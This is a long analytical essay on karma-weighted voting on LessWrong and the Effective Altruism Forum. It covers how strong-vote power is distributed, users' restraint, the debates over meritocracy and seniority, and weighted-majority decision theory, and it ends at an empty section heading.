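Voting power on LessWrong was distributed far less unequally than karma totals were. A user with 100,000 karma has a thousand times as much as a user with 100, but their strong votes are worth 13 points and 3 points respectively. Vote strength can also overstate a person's influence, because it is only the most they can add or subtract with one vote, and many people with powerful votes said they rarely used them. Anyone can work out vote strengths from public karma totals, but finding out how people actually voted is much harder because the team has published very little about who casts strong votes.

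### Who had the karma

The most useful count of LessWrong's users by karma comes from a game the site ran in 2022 for Petrov Day, which it marks every September. The day commemorates the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The team put a button on the front page that would take the page down, and gradually lowered the karma needed to press it. *Petrov Day Retrospective 2022* gives the number of users above several of these thresholds. The LessWrong leaderboard listed the exact karma totals of the top 50 users in 2026. *2018 Review* gives the number of people who could vote in the first annual review, which required at least 1,000 karma.

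| User karma | Strong vote | Users with this much or more | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 1,504 | September 2022 |
| 300 | 4 | 1,178 | September 2022 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 430 | early 2020 |
| 2,100 | 6 | 290 | September 2022 |
| 25,000 | 10 | 26 | 2026 |
| 50,000 | 11 | 7 | 2026 |
| 75,000 | 12 | 2 | 2026 |
| 100,000 | 13 | 1 | 2026 |

Yudkowsky had the most karma, with 161,838. The essayist Gwern Branwen came second with 81,865, and the fiftieth person had 15,875. The site had 183,988 accounts by then, though most of their owners probably never voted.

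Together the top 50 had 1.68 million karma. The 1,214 people who had between 200 and 2,100 karma in 2022 probably had less than half as much, or about 730,000 if they averaged 600 each. But the larger group had far more voting power. If everyone in both groups had cast a strong vote on the same post, the top 50 would have moved its score by 486 points and the 1,214 by at least 3,642.

In 2023 the developer who wrote the scale guessed that strong votes went up to about 10 points and that two or three users had that many. After others corrected him (Yudkowsky had 13), he said he had underestimated the "heavy-tailedness of karma". His guess about the number of users was probably also low, since 26 people had at least 10 points three years later. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* overestimated the maximum, saying that most long-term users had 8 or 9 points and a few had 14. Nobody on the 2026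 leaderboard had the 175,000 karma that a 14-point vote requires.

The developer also could not remember why the scale stops being logarithmic near the top. If each point above 11 had required twice as much karma as the last, only two users' votes would have changed. Yudkowsky would have had 12 points instead of 13, and Branwen 11 instead of 12.

### The estimate from the Effective Altruism Forum

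When the Effective Altruism Forum was preparing to adopt the scale in 2018, a user objected to giving anyone sixteen times a newcomer's voting power. A member of the team replied with a simple model. He assumed that each step up the scale had half as many users as the one below, so that half of all users had 1-point strong votes, a quarter had 2-point votes, an eighth had 3-point votes and so on. The average strength is then

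1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2

He then allowed for veterans being more active. If a person with a 16-point vote votes sixteen times as often as a newcomer, and everyone in between votes in proportion to their strength, the average vote is worth

(1/2 + 4/4 + 9/8 + 16/16 + …) / (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 6/2 = 3

The ratio divides the total points cast by the total number of votes. He concluded that the extra power was "a fairly light thumb on the scale".

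On the same assumptions, people whose strong votes are worth 8 points or more make up 0.8% of users. They are so active that they would cast 3.5% of the points even if every vote counted equally. Weighting roughly triples that share to about 11%, which is about fourteen times their share of users.

The assumption that the number of people halves at each step fits LessWrong's figures fairly well in the middle of the scale. In 2022, 1,178 people had more than 300 karma. Halving that number at each step would leave about 200 people with 2,100 karma, and there were 290. Halving again from 290 at each step up to 25,000 karma would leave about 32, and the 2026 leaderboard had 26. Above that level, the numbers fell faster than the assumption predicts.

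Visits on Petrov Day also offer a partial test of the assumption about activity. Excluding newly created accounts, 1,644 logged-in users visited LessWrong that day, and 335 of them (20%) had more than 300 karma. Among those who opened the front page, the share was 26%. In the model, users with that much karma would make up 10% of visitors if everyone were equally likely to visit, and 27% if the chance of visiting rose in proportion to vote strength. More established users were clearly more active, perhaps by almost as much as in the model.

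However, the count covers visitors rather than votes, and it includes each person once, however many comments they voted on. The day was also unusual, and a commenter pointed out that some people may have stayed away to avoid being tempted by the button.

The visitor data gives a rough idea of the top group's share of voting power among people using the site. If the strong votes of the 335 averaged 5.5 points and everyone else's averaged 2, a fifth of the visitors had about 41% of the total strength. The 26 people whose strong votes were worth at least 10 points in 2026 had 270 points between them, which would be about 6% of the total if they had all visited in 2022 with their 2026 strength. This is a high estimate, since some were probably absent and some had less karma in 2022.

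The least realistic assumption in the 2018 model is that every vote is a strong vote. If everyone cast only normal votes, the average vote would be worth 1.1 points instead of 3, and the top 0.8% would cast about 6% of the points instead of 11%. One Effective Altruism Forum user believed that the vast majority of votes there were normal, and therefore argued that high-karma users did not have a particularly large share of the power. The actual concentration depends on how often people at each karma level cast strong votes, which neither site has published.

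### One comment at a time

It takes eight newcomers to cancel one 8-point vote, though the developer who made the estimate also thought that a few newer users could swamp a veteran's vote. *Revisiting the karma system*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that its author had written fewer than a dozen posts but already had a strong vote worth 5 points and was close to getting 6. The author thought this was far too much compared with a beginner's vote, and worried particularly about comments, which get so few votes that one or two strong ones stand out.

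Suppose a newcomer writes a comment, which starts at 1 point, and six other newcomers upvote it. One person with a 9-point vote then strongly downvotes it, bringing the score to −2. The comment now looks unpopular, although seven people, including its author, thought it was worth having and one did not. One participant in *Vote power should scale with karma*, a 2025 discussion on the same forum, complained that in threads about animal welfare, a couple of heavy downvotes could quickly bury a reasonable comment. Another pointed out that the majority could respond with strong votes of their own, but don't know they are the majority.

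When people vote also matters. During LessWrong's 2018 test, one user noticed that people with votes worth 4 to 6 points tended to check the site early and often, so scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. A post's position on the front page depends on those first votes, so high-karma users may have had more influence over which posts people read than their share of the final score suggests.

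Another user worried about late votes. When hardly anyone is left in a thread to respond, someone with a 10-point vote can strongly upvote one comment and strongly downvote its rival, widening the gap between them by 20 points.

Weighting makes less difference when many people vote on the same things. In LessWrong's second annual review, 88 people voted. The team found no major differences between the results for users with at least 1,000 karma and the results for all voters, either among the top ten or so posts or among the 40 to 50 that were candidates for a book. The two sets of results could hardly have differed much, though, because high-karma users dominated the vote mainly through turnout, making up 61 of the 88 voters. Even so, most people who were eligible to vote in a review did not. Only 59 of the 430 eligible users took part in the first one, according to *2018 Review*.

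### Powerful votes that people rarely used

Several established LessWrong users said they became more careful with strong votes as those votes became worth more points. One, whose strong vote was worth 10 points in 2023, said that adding 10 points to a comment at once felt enormous because most comments had scores between 0 and 10. This user would have cast strong votes more often if they had been worth 4 points, and was readier to cast them on posts, where 10 points made less difference. Another user reported the same change and said they very rarely cast a strong vote on a comment if it would dramatically alter the score.

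One person who reviewed six weeks of their own voting history found that they had used strong votes on at most 1% or 2% of the comments they voted on, and somewhere between 5% and 25% of the posts. They almost never strongly upvoted their own comments and had strongly downvoted only one post, on a contentious political subject. But they said they often used their full voting power during controversies about the community's norms.

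These are a handful of volunteers, and people who overuse strong votes have less reason to describe their habits. Comment scores offer some independent support. The high-karma user who almost never cast strong votes thought, from scores on the site, that other high-karma users must be doing the same. This is a reasonable inference for comments, because if people with 10-point votes had used them freely, far fewer of the comments they liked would have scored below 10. The inference is weaker for posts, which often score so high that a 10-point vote would go unnoticed.

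Restraint in casting strong votes changes who has the most influence. In the 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user with a 9-point strong vote observed that someone with only 100 karma could affect scores more than they did by casting strong votes more often. The user was more worried that people could "self-nominate themselves for greater power" than about the scale itself.

The arithmetic supports this. Someone with 100 karma who makes every vote a strong one casts 300 points in 100 votes. A veteran with a 9-point strong vote casts 200 points in 100 normal votes, and would have to make about one vote in seven strong to reach 300. If the veteran used strong votes on comments as often as the LessWrong user above, those 100 votes would total at most 214 points. A moderately active newcomer who ignored the etiquette could therefore have more influence on comments than one of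 the most senior people on the site.

*Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* argued that the system favored people who were confident by temperament. It compared the forum to a party where some guests interrupt and others wait for a pause. Its author had noticed that she expressed her opinions more tentatively than many of her male friends, even when she was equally sure of them. She expected some people to use a strong vote on everything they wrote and others to think it rude ever to do so, because there was no well-known rule about when to use one.

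Posts are an exception to this restraint because each author automatically gives their own post a strong vote, and co-authors' votes add up. The same critic had co-written a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and as she remembered it, the two automatic strong votes gave it 8 or 9 points before anyone had read it.

### Whether restraint could last

In 2018, a critic called LessWrong's unclear line about strong votes an "asshole filter" because it rewarded people who ignored it. The critic also thought it was unpleasant for users to face a prisoner's dilemma every time they voted. Each user does better by voting strongly whatever the others do, but if everyone does so, strong votes no longer stand out. The critic argued that if the designers considered some use of a button wrong, they should not offer it.

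The developer who replied largely agreed. He added that the inconvenience of holding a button down did not filter people usefully, so unlimited strong votes would introduce "random noise" by giving more weight to people who did not mind it.

The critic's preferred solution was to encourage everyone to use strong votes freely. That would have been fairer to scrupulous people, but it would also have given high-karma users much more power. Yudkowsky's normal vote counts twice as much as a newcomer's, while his strong vote counts thirteen times as much as a newcomer's strong vote. High-karma users' restraint in casting strong votes therefore did a lot to keep influence fairly equal.

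In 2023 another LessWrong user argued that the system encouraged this kind of escalation. They compared it to range voting, in which voters give each candidate a score. Voters can help their favorite most by giving it the maximum score and its rivals the minimum, even if their real preferences are mild. The more people on a forum suspect each other of doing this, the more reason they have to do it too. One participant in the discussion had stopped casting strong votes because they thought it was unethical to exaggerate their voice, but expected to lose that inhibition if enough others did it or seemed to.

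Someone replied that the community had given these users more voting power through years of votes, and that using it as intended was good. This answers the ethical worry, but suspicion would still lead people to use strong votes more often than intended.

Voters seem to have been least restrained in heated arguments. The user who started the 2023 discussion cited the Effective Altruism Forum's debates over an old email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They thought similarly reasonable comments there had received very different scores, and could no longer tell whether a score reflected general opinion or a few unrestrained voters. In another dispute on that forum, a user suspected that a handful of people might be casting strong votes on every comment in one direction. If so, the organization being criticized could reasonably take the scores less seriously.

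None of these people could see the votes, so their suspicions do not establish that anyone was abusing the system. There is also little sign that escalation spread to ordinary discussions. Five years after strong votes arrived on LessWrong, established users still described using them with restraint. But during controversies, readers most want to know what the community thinks, and a few determined people had the strongest motive to distort the results.

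### Votes that identify the voter

Users with the most powerful votes had another reason to hold back, because others might recognize their votes. In 2026, only one LessWrong user could move a score by 13 points with a single vote, and only one other could move it by 12. Five users had 11-point votes and nineteen had 10-point votes.

Guessing who voted from a jump in a score is unreliable, because several smaller votes can add up to the same number. A user who raised the issue in 2018 found this uncertainty more stressful than a site like Facebook, where everyone can see who liked what, because neither person in a conversation could be sure what the other knew.

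The same thing happened on the Effective Altruism Forum at lower karma levels, because fewer people had large totals. At one point, fifteen users there had 9-point votes, the strongest on the site. One of them wished the software would occasionally count a 9-point vote as 8 points, and an 8-point vote as 9, to make voters harder to identify.

LessWrong's team began multiplying people's votes in the annual review by their strong-vote strength. If it had published the multiplied figures, a vote that was a multiple of 13 could have identified Yudkowsky as the voter. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* therefore shows each of the 408 participants' votes before multiplication.

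Someone with a 4-point vote had much less to worry about, since hundreds of other people could have cast it.

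## Whether established users should have stronger votes

Karma-weighted voting resembles plutocracy, or rule by the rich, in that users with more karma get more voting power. LessWrong's team defended its system on meritocratic grounds. In a meritocracy, power goes to the people who are best at the task, which on a forum is telling good writing from bad. The system also partly resembles rule by seniority, in which power goes to whoever has been there longest. On most forums, the members with the most karma, the best judgement and the longest history are often the same people, so it is hard to tell which label fits until someone has one of these without the others.

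### Karma as wealth

Cryptocurrencies offer a clearer example of plutocracy. In *Voting on How Zcash Should Be Governed is a Trivially Easy Problem*, a discussion about control of the cryptocurrency Zcash, one participant considered weighting votes by how many coins people held and for how long. The participant first called this plutocracy, then decided it was paying to vote, because anyone could get more votes by borrowing coins and paying the interest.

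LessWrong users can't buy, borrow or give away karma. During an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023, a user who thought a newcomer deserved more influence wished for a way to transfer some of their own. The nearest thing to buying karma is asking friends or employees for votes. The Effective Altruism Forum's moderators sometimes found people asking coworkers to upvote an organization's announcement, and warned that they might ban anyone who did this.

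Karma still resembles wealth because people accumulate it and it gives them power. In one way it is better than money, because a rich person who buys political advertising has less money afterwards, while a LessWrong user can cast 13-point votes repeatedly without losing karma.

Karma also tends to produce more karma. A LessWrong user can't gain karma by voting for their own posts, but a group whose members like each other's writing can raise one another's karma and therefore voting power. Howard (2025), in *Poll*, asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum whether vote power should scale with karma. In reply, a commenter called Knight Lee imagined a faction of 67 people and a faction of 33, each upvoting only its own members. If vote strength were proportional to karma, the larger faction's comments would soon score four times as much as the smaller one's, then eight, then sixteen.

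Lee added that this didn't happen in practice because vote strength rises much more slowly than karma. The published scale supports this explanation. Suppose members of the larger faction have 4,000 karma each and members of the smaller one have 2,000. Their strong votes are worth 7 and 6 points, so if everyone votes strongly, the larger faction outscores the smaller by 469 points to 198, or 2.4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. If this raises the larger faction's karma to 2.4 times the smaller one's, its members have about 4,700 each, but their strong votes are still worth 7 points, so the faction's advantage stops growing.

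Karma does not decay with time. According to LessWrong, vote strength depends only on a user's total karma, so people do not lose vote strength by leaving. Their karma may even rise while they are away, as new readers upvote their old posts.

But other people can reduce a user's voting power. Bob Jacobs, a critic of the system, wrote in the discussion of Howard's poll that while he was arguing against "HBD" (human biodiversity, a label for claims about inborn differences between races), people also downvoted his earlier writing, which reduced his voting power. He thought the system encouraged this because a vote on someone's writing is also a vote on how much say they should have. The forum's rules prohibit mass downvoting of one person, but Jacobs pointed out that moderators would not notice a few votes at a time.

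Moderators can take voting power away too. One way to stop Eugine_Nier's downvotes in 2014 was to wipe out his karma, because the old site capped each user's downvotes based on karma. *[moderator action] Eugine_Nier is now banned for mass downvote harassment* records that the maintainers instead stopped all banned users from voting.

### A veteran, an expert and a prolific commenter

Of the three labels, plutocracy best fits the case of a user who earned 12,000 karma before 2015, left, and came back in 2026. Their strong vote would be worth 9 points on the day they returned, even if they had read nothing on the site for a decade and didn't know which arguments others had since refuted. Their voting power comes from karma, which they own and kept after they stopped contributing. Seniority alone wouldn't give them this power, since someone who had read LessWrong every day since 2009 without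 writing anything would have a 1-point vote.

An expert newcomer is in the opposite position. In the 2023 argument, one Effective Altruism Forum user objected to having about 3.5 times as much voting weight as Jobst Heitzig, who works on voting theory, just because Heitzig was too busy with a successful academic career to build up a history of posts. The user wrote that weighted karma favored people whose time had a low market value, as long job interviews do. Someone replied that Heitzig was very unrepresentative of newcomers. The first user answered that new posters ranged from fairly clever to extremely thoughtful, and that the karma system hid them all.

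An expert who joins LessWrong can catch up with established users, but slowly. Three posts that each earn 100 points from other readers would give them a 4-point strong vote. A 6-point strong vote would take ten such posts in total, which might be a year's work for someone who writes carefully and has another job.

A user can also earn a powerful strong vote by writing many unremarkable comments, because karma is a sum. If 2,000 comments each earn 3 points from other people, their author has 6,000 karma and an 8-point strong vote. That takes a little over one comment a day for five years. Someone who writes ten excellent posts that earn 150 points each has 1,500 karma and a 6-point strong vote. The commenter has in one sense done more for the site by keeping discussions going, and deserves thanks for it, but that isn't a reason to trust their judgement more.

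Real users also reached the same vote strength by different routes. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), a long criticism of a moderation decision, gives figures for several authors. Duncan Sabien had more than 14,000 karma and 16 posts that moderators had featured as Curated. DirectedEvolution had 12,500 karma and 144 posts, none of them Curated. Both totals give a 9-point strong vote. Moderators curate few posts, so a good author may have none, but user karma doesn't distinguish a few widely admired posts from a large body of work.

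Users got karma by writing things that others liked, which weakens the charge that karma-weighted voting is plutocratic. The charge is stronger when applied to what happened afterward, because users could keep their karma indefinitely, vote without using it up, and apply it to subjects they had never written about.

### Whether karma identifies good judges

The case for weighting depends on the claims that some people judge writing better than others, that user karma identifies them, that the scale gives them about the right advantage, and that unequal votes protect a site when many newcomers arrive at once.

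Hardly anyone disputed that some users have better judgement than others. A commenter on Howard's poll argued that experience matters especially for judging originality, because a newcomer can't easily tell whether a community has already discussed an idea. This is a good argument for trusting people who have read a lot, but users earn karma by writing. Another commenter, Guy Raveh, accepted that users with very little karma should have less power, but thought effective altruists were wrong to assume that someone who had read and thought a great deal about a subject must understand it better.

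Toby Tremlett, who announced the event at which Howard ran his poll, defended karma most directly. He called it an imperfect but very helpful measure of how useful a writer had been to the forum, and inferred that people with high karma usually had good taste in others' writing. A user called titotal disagreed that karma measured usefulness, arguing that the people with the most karma were those who commented a lot in a tone that suited the forum. In titotal's view, giving them stronger votes reinforced the forum's existing norms, whereas titotal would have liked more humor.

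The second step is also uncertain, since writing and judging are different skills. Good editors are often unremarkable authors, and some excellent authors have poor taste. Michael Dickens, a writer on the forum, had the impression that its heaviest users were too ready to upvote shallow posts and posts about community drama, though he acknowledged that the average user might be worse.

One supporter compared weighted voting to a market, in which people with a good record gain influence. The comparison is incomplete, because an investor who makes bad bets loses money and has less to bet next time, while a LessWrong user who upvotes bad posts loses no karma. User karma depends on what people write, not on how they vote, so someone who writes excellent posts but judges other people's posts badly would keep a powerful vote.

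In another discussion on the same forum, about recruiting friends to vote, a critic objected that karma earned in one field counted in every other. Someone with popular posts about the risk of human extinction could cast powerful votes on animal advocacy, while an outside expert on animals had almost no say. The critic also thought that people who were already influential when they joined earned karma much more easily. A high-karma user replied that he wrote under a pseudonym and had no job in effective altruism, so prominence had not helped him, though he admitted he was only one example. He also guessed that the average user with 5,000 karma earned mainly on global health would still be better at spotting good work on extinction risk than the average user with 100 karma.

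If he was right about averages, weighting could improve scores overall even though it treated particular experts unfairly. A commenter on *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* made a similar argument in reply to Czynski: if people with better judgement tend to earn more karma, the benefit of listening to them may outweigh the harm of giving power to people with status. The commenter said Czynski had shown only that this harm was possible, but did not measure the benefit either, saying only that one should certainly expect it.

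The LessWrong staff member who told Czynski that he wanted people who had "proven themselves" to have more say cited some evidence from the site's history. He listed writers, among them Evan Hubinger and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had arrived as newcomers, gained a reputation by writing excellent posts and gone on to shape the site's culture. The list counts against the idea that LessWrong's established users kept newcomers out. However, it can't show whether anyone is missing, because a talented writer who received two strong downvotes on a first post and never returned would have left almost no trace.

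Neel Nanda, a commenter on Howard's poll, argued that equal voting would help only if there were valuable posts with low scores that would have scored highly under more democratic voting. He guessed that there were few such posts, and that the benefit of selecting for quality outweighed the harm of any penalty on dissent. Another participant had asked how people could change the community's direction through posts when those who had done well under its current direction had the strongest votes. Nanda thought a post changed minds by being well reasoned, persuasive and widely read, and that moving a flawed post up the page might only make people more opposed to it.

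The ban of Said Achmiz, a longtime commenter, is an awkward case for the idea that karma identifies people to trust. In 2025 he said he had about five times as much karma as another user, who had roughly 4,000, which would give him about 20,000 karma and a 9-point strong vote. He had earned his karma mostly from comments, many of which asked for definitions or examples. Habryka (2025), in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, described him as a commenter with uniquely bad effects on the site and banned him for three years.

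If Habryka, the head moderator, was right about Achmiz, the karma system had given one of LessWrong's stronger votes to someone who was driving authors away. Achmiz's defenders considered him one of the site's best critics, and if he was, his karma was a better guide to his value than Habryka's opinion. A moderator wrote that "net-karma really is not a reliable guide" when explaining why the site could not deal with such cases automatically.

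### How much more weight a better judge deserves

Even if karma identifies better judges, their votes might deserve slightly more weight than a newcomer's, or vastly more. Economic theory has an exact answer for a simplified version of this problem. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) studies people who share a goal but differ in their ability to see how to reach it, such as the heads of production, marketing and personnel who together manage a firm.

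Their model goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about juries and voting in 1785. A group must choose between two options, one of which is correct, and nothing favors either option in advance. Each member decides independently and has a known probability *p* of being right. As Nitzan and Paroush, in *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, restate their result, the best rule is a weighted majority in which each person's vote is proportional to the logarithm of their odds of being right:

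weight = log(p / (1 − p))

An example with two voters shows why. If someone is right 75% of the time, their vote for an option makes the odds 3 to 1 in its favor. For someone who is right 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If the two decide independently and agree, the odds multiply to 4.5 to 1, or about an 82% chance that they are right. If they disagree, dividing 3 by 1.5 gives odds of 2 to 1 that the better judge is right. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds, so a group that weights each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds always picks the option that is more likely to be correct. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because their odds are 1 to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

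On LessWrong, the user with the most karma had a 13-point strong vote in 2026, against 1 point for a newcomer. If the newcomer is right 55% of the time, the odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22 to 1. To justify a weight of 13, the veteran would need those odds raised to the thirteenth power, or 13.6 to 1, which means being right about 93% of the time. Thirteen newcomers who independently agreed would also be right 93% of the time. For normal votes, the ratio is at most 2 to 1, so the veteran would need to be right only about 60% of the time.

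These results depend heavily on how often the newcomers are right. The table shows how often the established user must be right to deserve each of three vote weights, including the 6-point strong vote that comes with 1,000 karma.

| Newcomer is right | 2-to-1 weight | 6-to-1 weight | 13-to-1 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| 55% | 60% | 77% | 93% |
| 60% | 69% | 92% | 99.5% |
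| 70% | 84% | 99.4% | 99.998% |

If newcomers do little better than chance, a 13-to-1 weight is reasonable, because the veteran needs to be right only 63% of the time. No veteran could be accurate enough to justify that weight if newcomers are right 70% of the time. The steep part of the scale makes sense only if new users have very poor judgement. The 2-to-1 weight for normal votes is plausible in every row.

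Giving one voter too much weight can make a group's decisions worse than giving everyone equal weight. Suppose the veteran is right 70% of the time and newcomers are right 55% of the time. The veteran's vote should then get a little over 4 points. If nine newcomers upvote a comment and the veteran casts a 13-point downvote, the veteran wins, even though the newcomers would be right about 72% of the time in such cases.

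Equal votes can be the best choice even when people's abilities differ. Suppose the firm's three department heads are right 60%, 58% and 55% of the time. The best head's log-odds weight is smaller than the other two combined, so the weighted rule always gives the same answer as a simple majority vote. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives general conditions under which equal votes are optimal, and conditions under which it is best to let only the most competent members vote, with equal weight. The Alignment Forum also restricted who could vote, though it appears to have weighted the votes.

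If one person's weight exceeds everyone else's combined, the group should do what that person says. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* calls this the "elitist expert rule" and places it at the opposite end from simple majority, with weighted voting in between. A veteran who was right 93% of the time should be able to overrule up to twelve newcomers who were each right 55% of the time.

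### Why forum votes don't fit the theorem

The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer. A vote on LessWrong has no obvious one, because the site asks readers to upvote what they want to see more of. The department heads all wanted the firm to do well, but readers want different things from a forum. A reader who cares about mathematics and one who cares about community norms may both judge a post perfectly and still vote in opposite directions. This is a problem even if an upvote counts as correct whenever most well-informed readers would value the post after careful thought.

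Voters' abilities are also unknown, so LessWrong uses karma as a proxy, with a single number for all subjects. Under the theorem, a statistics expert's vote would have a large weight on a statistical post and perhaps a small one on a post about diet, but on LessWrong both votes have the same strength.

The voters don't decide independently either. They can usually see the current score, and some deliberately vote to move it towards what they think it should be. Established users have often read the same essays and know each other, so they may make the same mistakes. Three veterans who are each right 93% of the time deserve 39 points between them if they judge separately. If they always agree because they rely on the same friend's opinion, they deserve 13 in total, since the second and third votes add no information. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. (Whether visible scores also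 pull people towards popular opinions is a further problem, which weighting could make worse.)

In the theorem, everyone votes once with a fixed weight. LessWrong's users choose what to vote on and how strongly, which could be an advantage. A veteran who casts normal votes on most things and a 13-point vote only when certain might well be right on 93% of those strong votes. But a newcomer with fewer than 10 karma can't express certainty this way, because their normal and strong votes are both worth 1 point. An expert who joins to correct an error in their own field can't use a vote to show that they are nearly always right on that particular subject.

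Finally, the model is about choosing between two options, while a forum uses scores to rank hundreds of posts. A score also depends on how many people saw the post, so a mediocre post with many readers can outrank an excellent one with few, however well the site weights votes.

The theorem supports giving better judges more weight in principle, but it doesn't support any particular scale of vote weights for a forum. In practice, it is mainly useful for showing how much a supporter of 13-point votes has to assume.

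### Protection against a rush of newcomers

Habryka defended the system more on grounds of stability than of merit. When a LessWrong user wrote in 2023 that strong votes reduced their trust in scores, he replied that weighting should increase that trust because it prevented passing crowds from setting the scores, as they often did on Reddit once a post reached the front page.

This argument requires only that established users know what the site is for and can outvote a crowd when necessary, not that they are wise. Suppose a post becomes popular elsewhere and 200 people with new accounts upvote it, while 40 regulars with 1,000 karma each downvote it. If every vote counted for 1 point, the score would be 160. If the regulars cast normal downvotes worth 2 points, it would be 120, and if they all cast 6-point strong downvotes, it would be −40. Normal downvotes still leave the score high, so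 the protection depends on established users being willing to cast strong votes, which many of them avoid.

The argument also doesn't justify increasing vote strength further once a user is established. In the 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one user agreed that a sudden influx should not change the site's culture but asked why a cutoff at about 200 karma wouldn't prevent this. A supporter answered that karma showed how much the community trusted someone, that the scale already gave diminishing returns, and that newcomers should learn how a place worked before trying to change it. The supporter added that people who disliked this could go elsewhere.

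That defence is openly based on seniority. It gives weight to existing members' wishes whether or not those members have better judgment. This is a reasonable way to run a club, but the critics thought the forum was more than that. One of them had run a utilitarianism forum that in effect merged into the Effective Altruism Forum because competing with it made little sense. He argued that nowhere else had any chance of influencing the movement, so telling people to leave was a poor answer.

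Moderators liked strong votes partly because other users' downvotes saved them work. Tremlett said that scaled votes were part of what made moderation sustainable, and that he usually agreed with the negative scores he saw on posts. Titotal was unconvinced, pointing out that the Effective Altruism Forum received about ten posts and thirty comments on a typical day, while Reddit's community for the spreadsheet program Excel was roughly three times as active and relied entirely on volunteer moderators. Another user replied that Excel users didn't have to cope with events like the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism.

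That commenter, who posts as Jason, still doubted that moderation required such a steep scale. He gave an example in which nine people cast normal upvotes worth 2 points each and three cast strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points. The comment ends up at −6 even though three quarters of the voters upvoted it. He noted that most parliamentary rulebooks require more than a simple majority to cut off debate, whereas strong votes could let a minority do so.

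Comparisons with Reddit are inconclusive. Reddit has an effective altruism community in which all votes are equal. One user found its discussions "not great" but couldn't tell whether the cause was equal voting or having fewer committed participants. Another user looked at the community's front page in 2023 and found only one post critical of effective altruism, so equal voting didn't appear to have let hostile outsiders take over. Reddit's highly regarded history forum, AskHistorians, also has equal votes, but its moderators are strict. A site can apparently keep its standards through weighted voting or active moderation, and LessWrong uses both.

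### When insiders dominate a discussion

By 2025 Habryka was also describing the opposite problem, of votes coming from too few people. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, he wrote that Achmiz's first comment under a post usually got upvotes, since readers seldom downvote questions, but that fewer people voted on each successive reply. He believed that by about the third level of replies, nearly all the votes came from LessWrong's moderators and a very small group of extremely active users who took a strong interest in Achmiz.

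Achmiz's replies went up and the author's went down unless the moderators voted, in which case the scores swung wildly because everyone involved had a very powerful vote. An author trying to learn what LessWrong thought of their post would see large positive and negative scores without knowing that a few people had produced them. Habryka wrote that voting failed at its purpose when a small group dominated it and nobody could tell.

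He was inferring this pattern from scores, because moderators look at individual voting records only when they suspect serious abuse, and he said nothing in it would have convinced him to ban anyone. He was unsure what to do about it. The problem made him more interested in bans, because a banned user loses the right to vote, but he noted that limiting how often someone could vote might achieve the same thing. He also warned that the team might have to adopt a less expressive voting system if people abused the current one.

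*Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* takes a much more favorable view of votes. It argues that readers can downvote questions that aren't worth answering, and that good answers often earn high scores while probing questions rarely do, so an author should gain from answering critics. This may be true at the top of a busy thread, but it is less likely several replies down, where, if Habryka was right, most of the people who might have corrected a misleading score have stopped reading.

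LessWrong uses the same voting scale no matter how many people vote, though large and small groups of voters call for different scales. Strong votes let a few dozen regulars protect the site's standards when hundreds of outsiders vote on a popular post, but they also let two people decide how a long argument looks to everyone else when only six vote on it.

### The 2025 poll

Henry Howard posted his question on April 28, 2025, the first day of the EA Forum's DIY Debate Week, when users could attach polls to their posts. His own normal votes were worth 2 points and his strong votes 6. He was mainly worried about groupthink, though he conceded it was hard to prove. He also thought the system made the forum look cultish to outsiders. He was a little ambivalent because weighted votes also made sockpuppets less effective.

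At least 67 people placed themselves on a scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement with the statement "Vote power should scale with karma". Of the twelve comments that showed their writer's position, nine were on the agreeing side, though the median was only 56% agreement. Bob Jacobs disagreed most strongly, at 90%.

Many supporters wanted a flatter scale, and nobody who commented asked for a steeper one. Nick Laing, whose strong vote was worth 8 points, suggested that 4 or 5 would be enough. Other supporters wanted vote strength to stop growing at some point or to rise a little less steeply. Dickens, who disliked strong votes altogether, said he would be more comfortable if they stopped growing at 1,000 karma.

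The poll counted everyone equally, but its sample was not representative, because people chose whether to respond and their names appeared beside their answers. The forum's first polls of this kind had been anonymous. In the comments on *DIY debate week (April 28 - May 4th)*, a user suggested that some questions would be better with a confidential option. This poll's question may have been one of them, since it asked people to say publicly whether their colleagues' opinions should count for more than other people's.

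More fundamentally, Jacobs argued that any poll held on the forum will overstate support for the karma system, because people who dislike it tend to leave or use the forum less, as he had. A commenter pointed him to Reddit, where everyone's vote is equal. Jacobs wrote that he already posted there and didn't love it, but at least using it didn't disgust him.

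## Whether weighted votes encourage conformity

If Jacobs was right that people who dislike the karma system tend to leave, the remaining users' opinions will look more uniform than those of everyone who has used the forum. Critics often say that weighted votes make a community conformist, by which they mean at least three different things. Readers may copy the scores they see, which researchers call herding. Through a feedback loop, a camp that already has a majority may earn more karma, and so stronger votes, until nobody can outvote it. And people with unpopular opinions may censor themselves by writing nothing.

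Each claim needs different evidence. To show herding, researchers have to change scores at random and see whether later readers vote differently, because a good comment collects upvotes even if nobody is influenced by earlier votes. A feedback loop would show up in a site's voting records as a widening gap in vote strength between people who disagree. Self-censorship is the hardest to detect because the posts are missing, so the evidence is mostly what people say about drafts they never published.

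All three can happen on a forum where every vote counts equally, so someone who blames weighting has to show that it makes them worse.

### Czynski's argument

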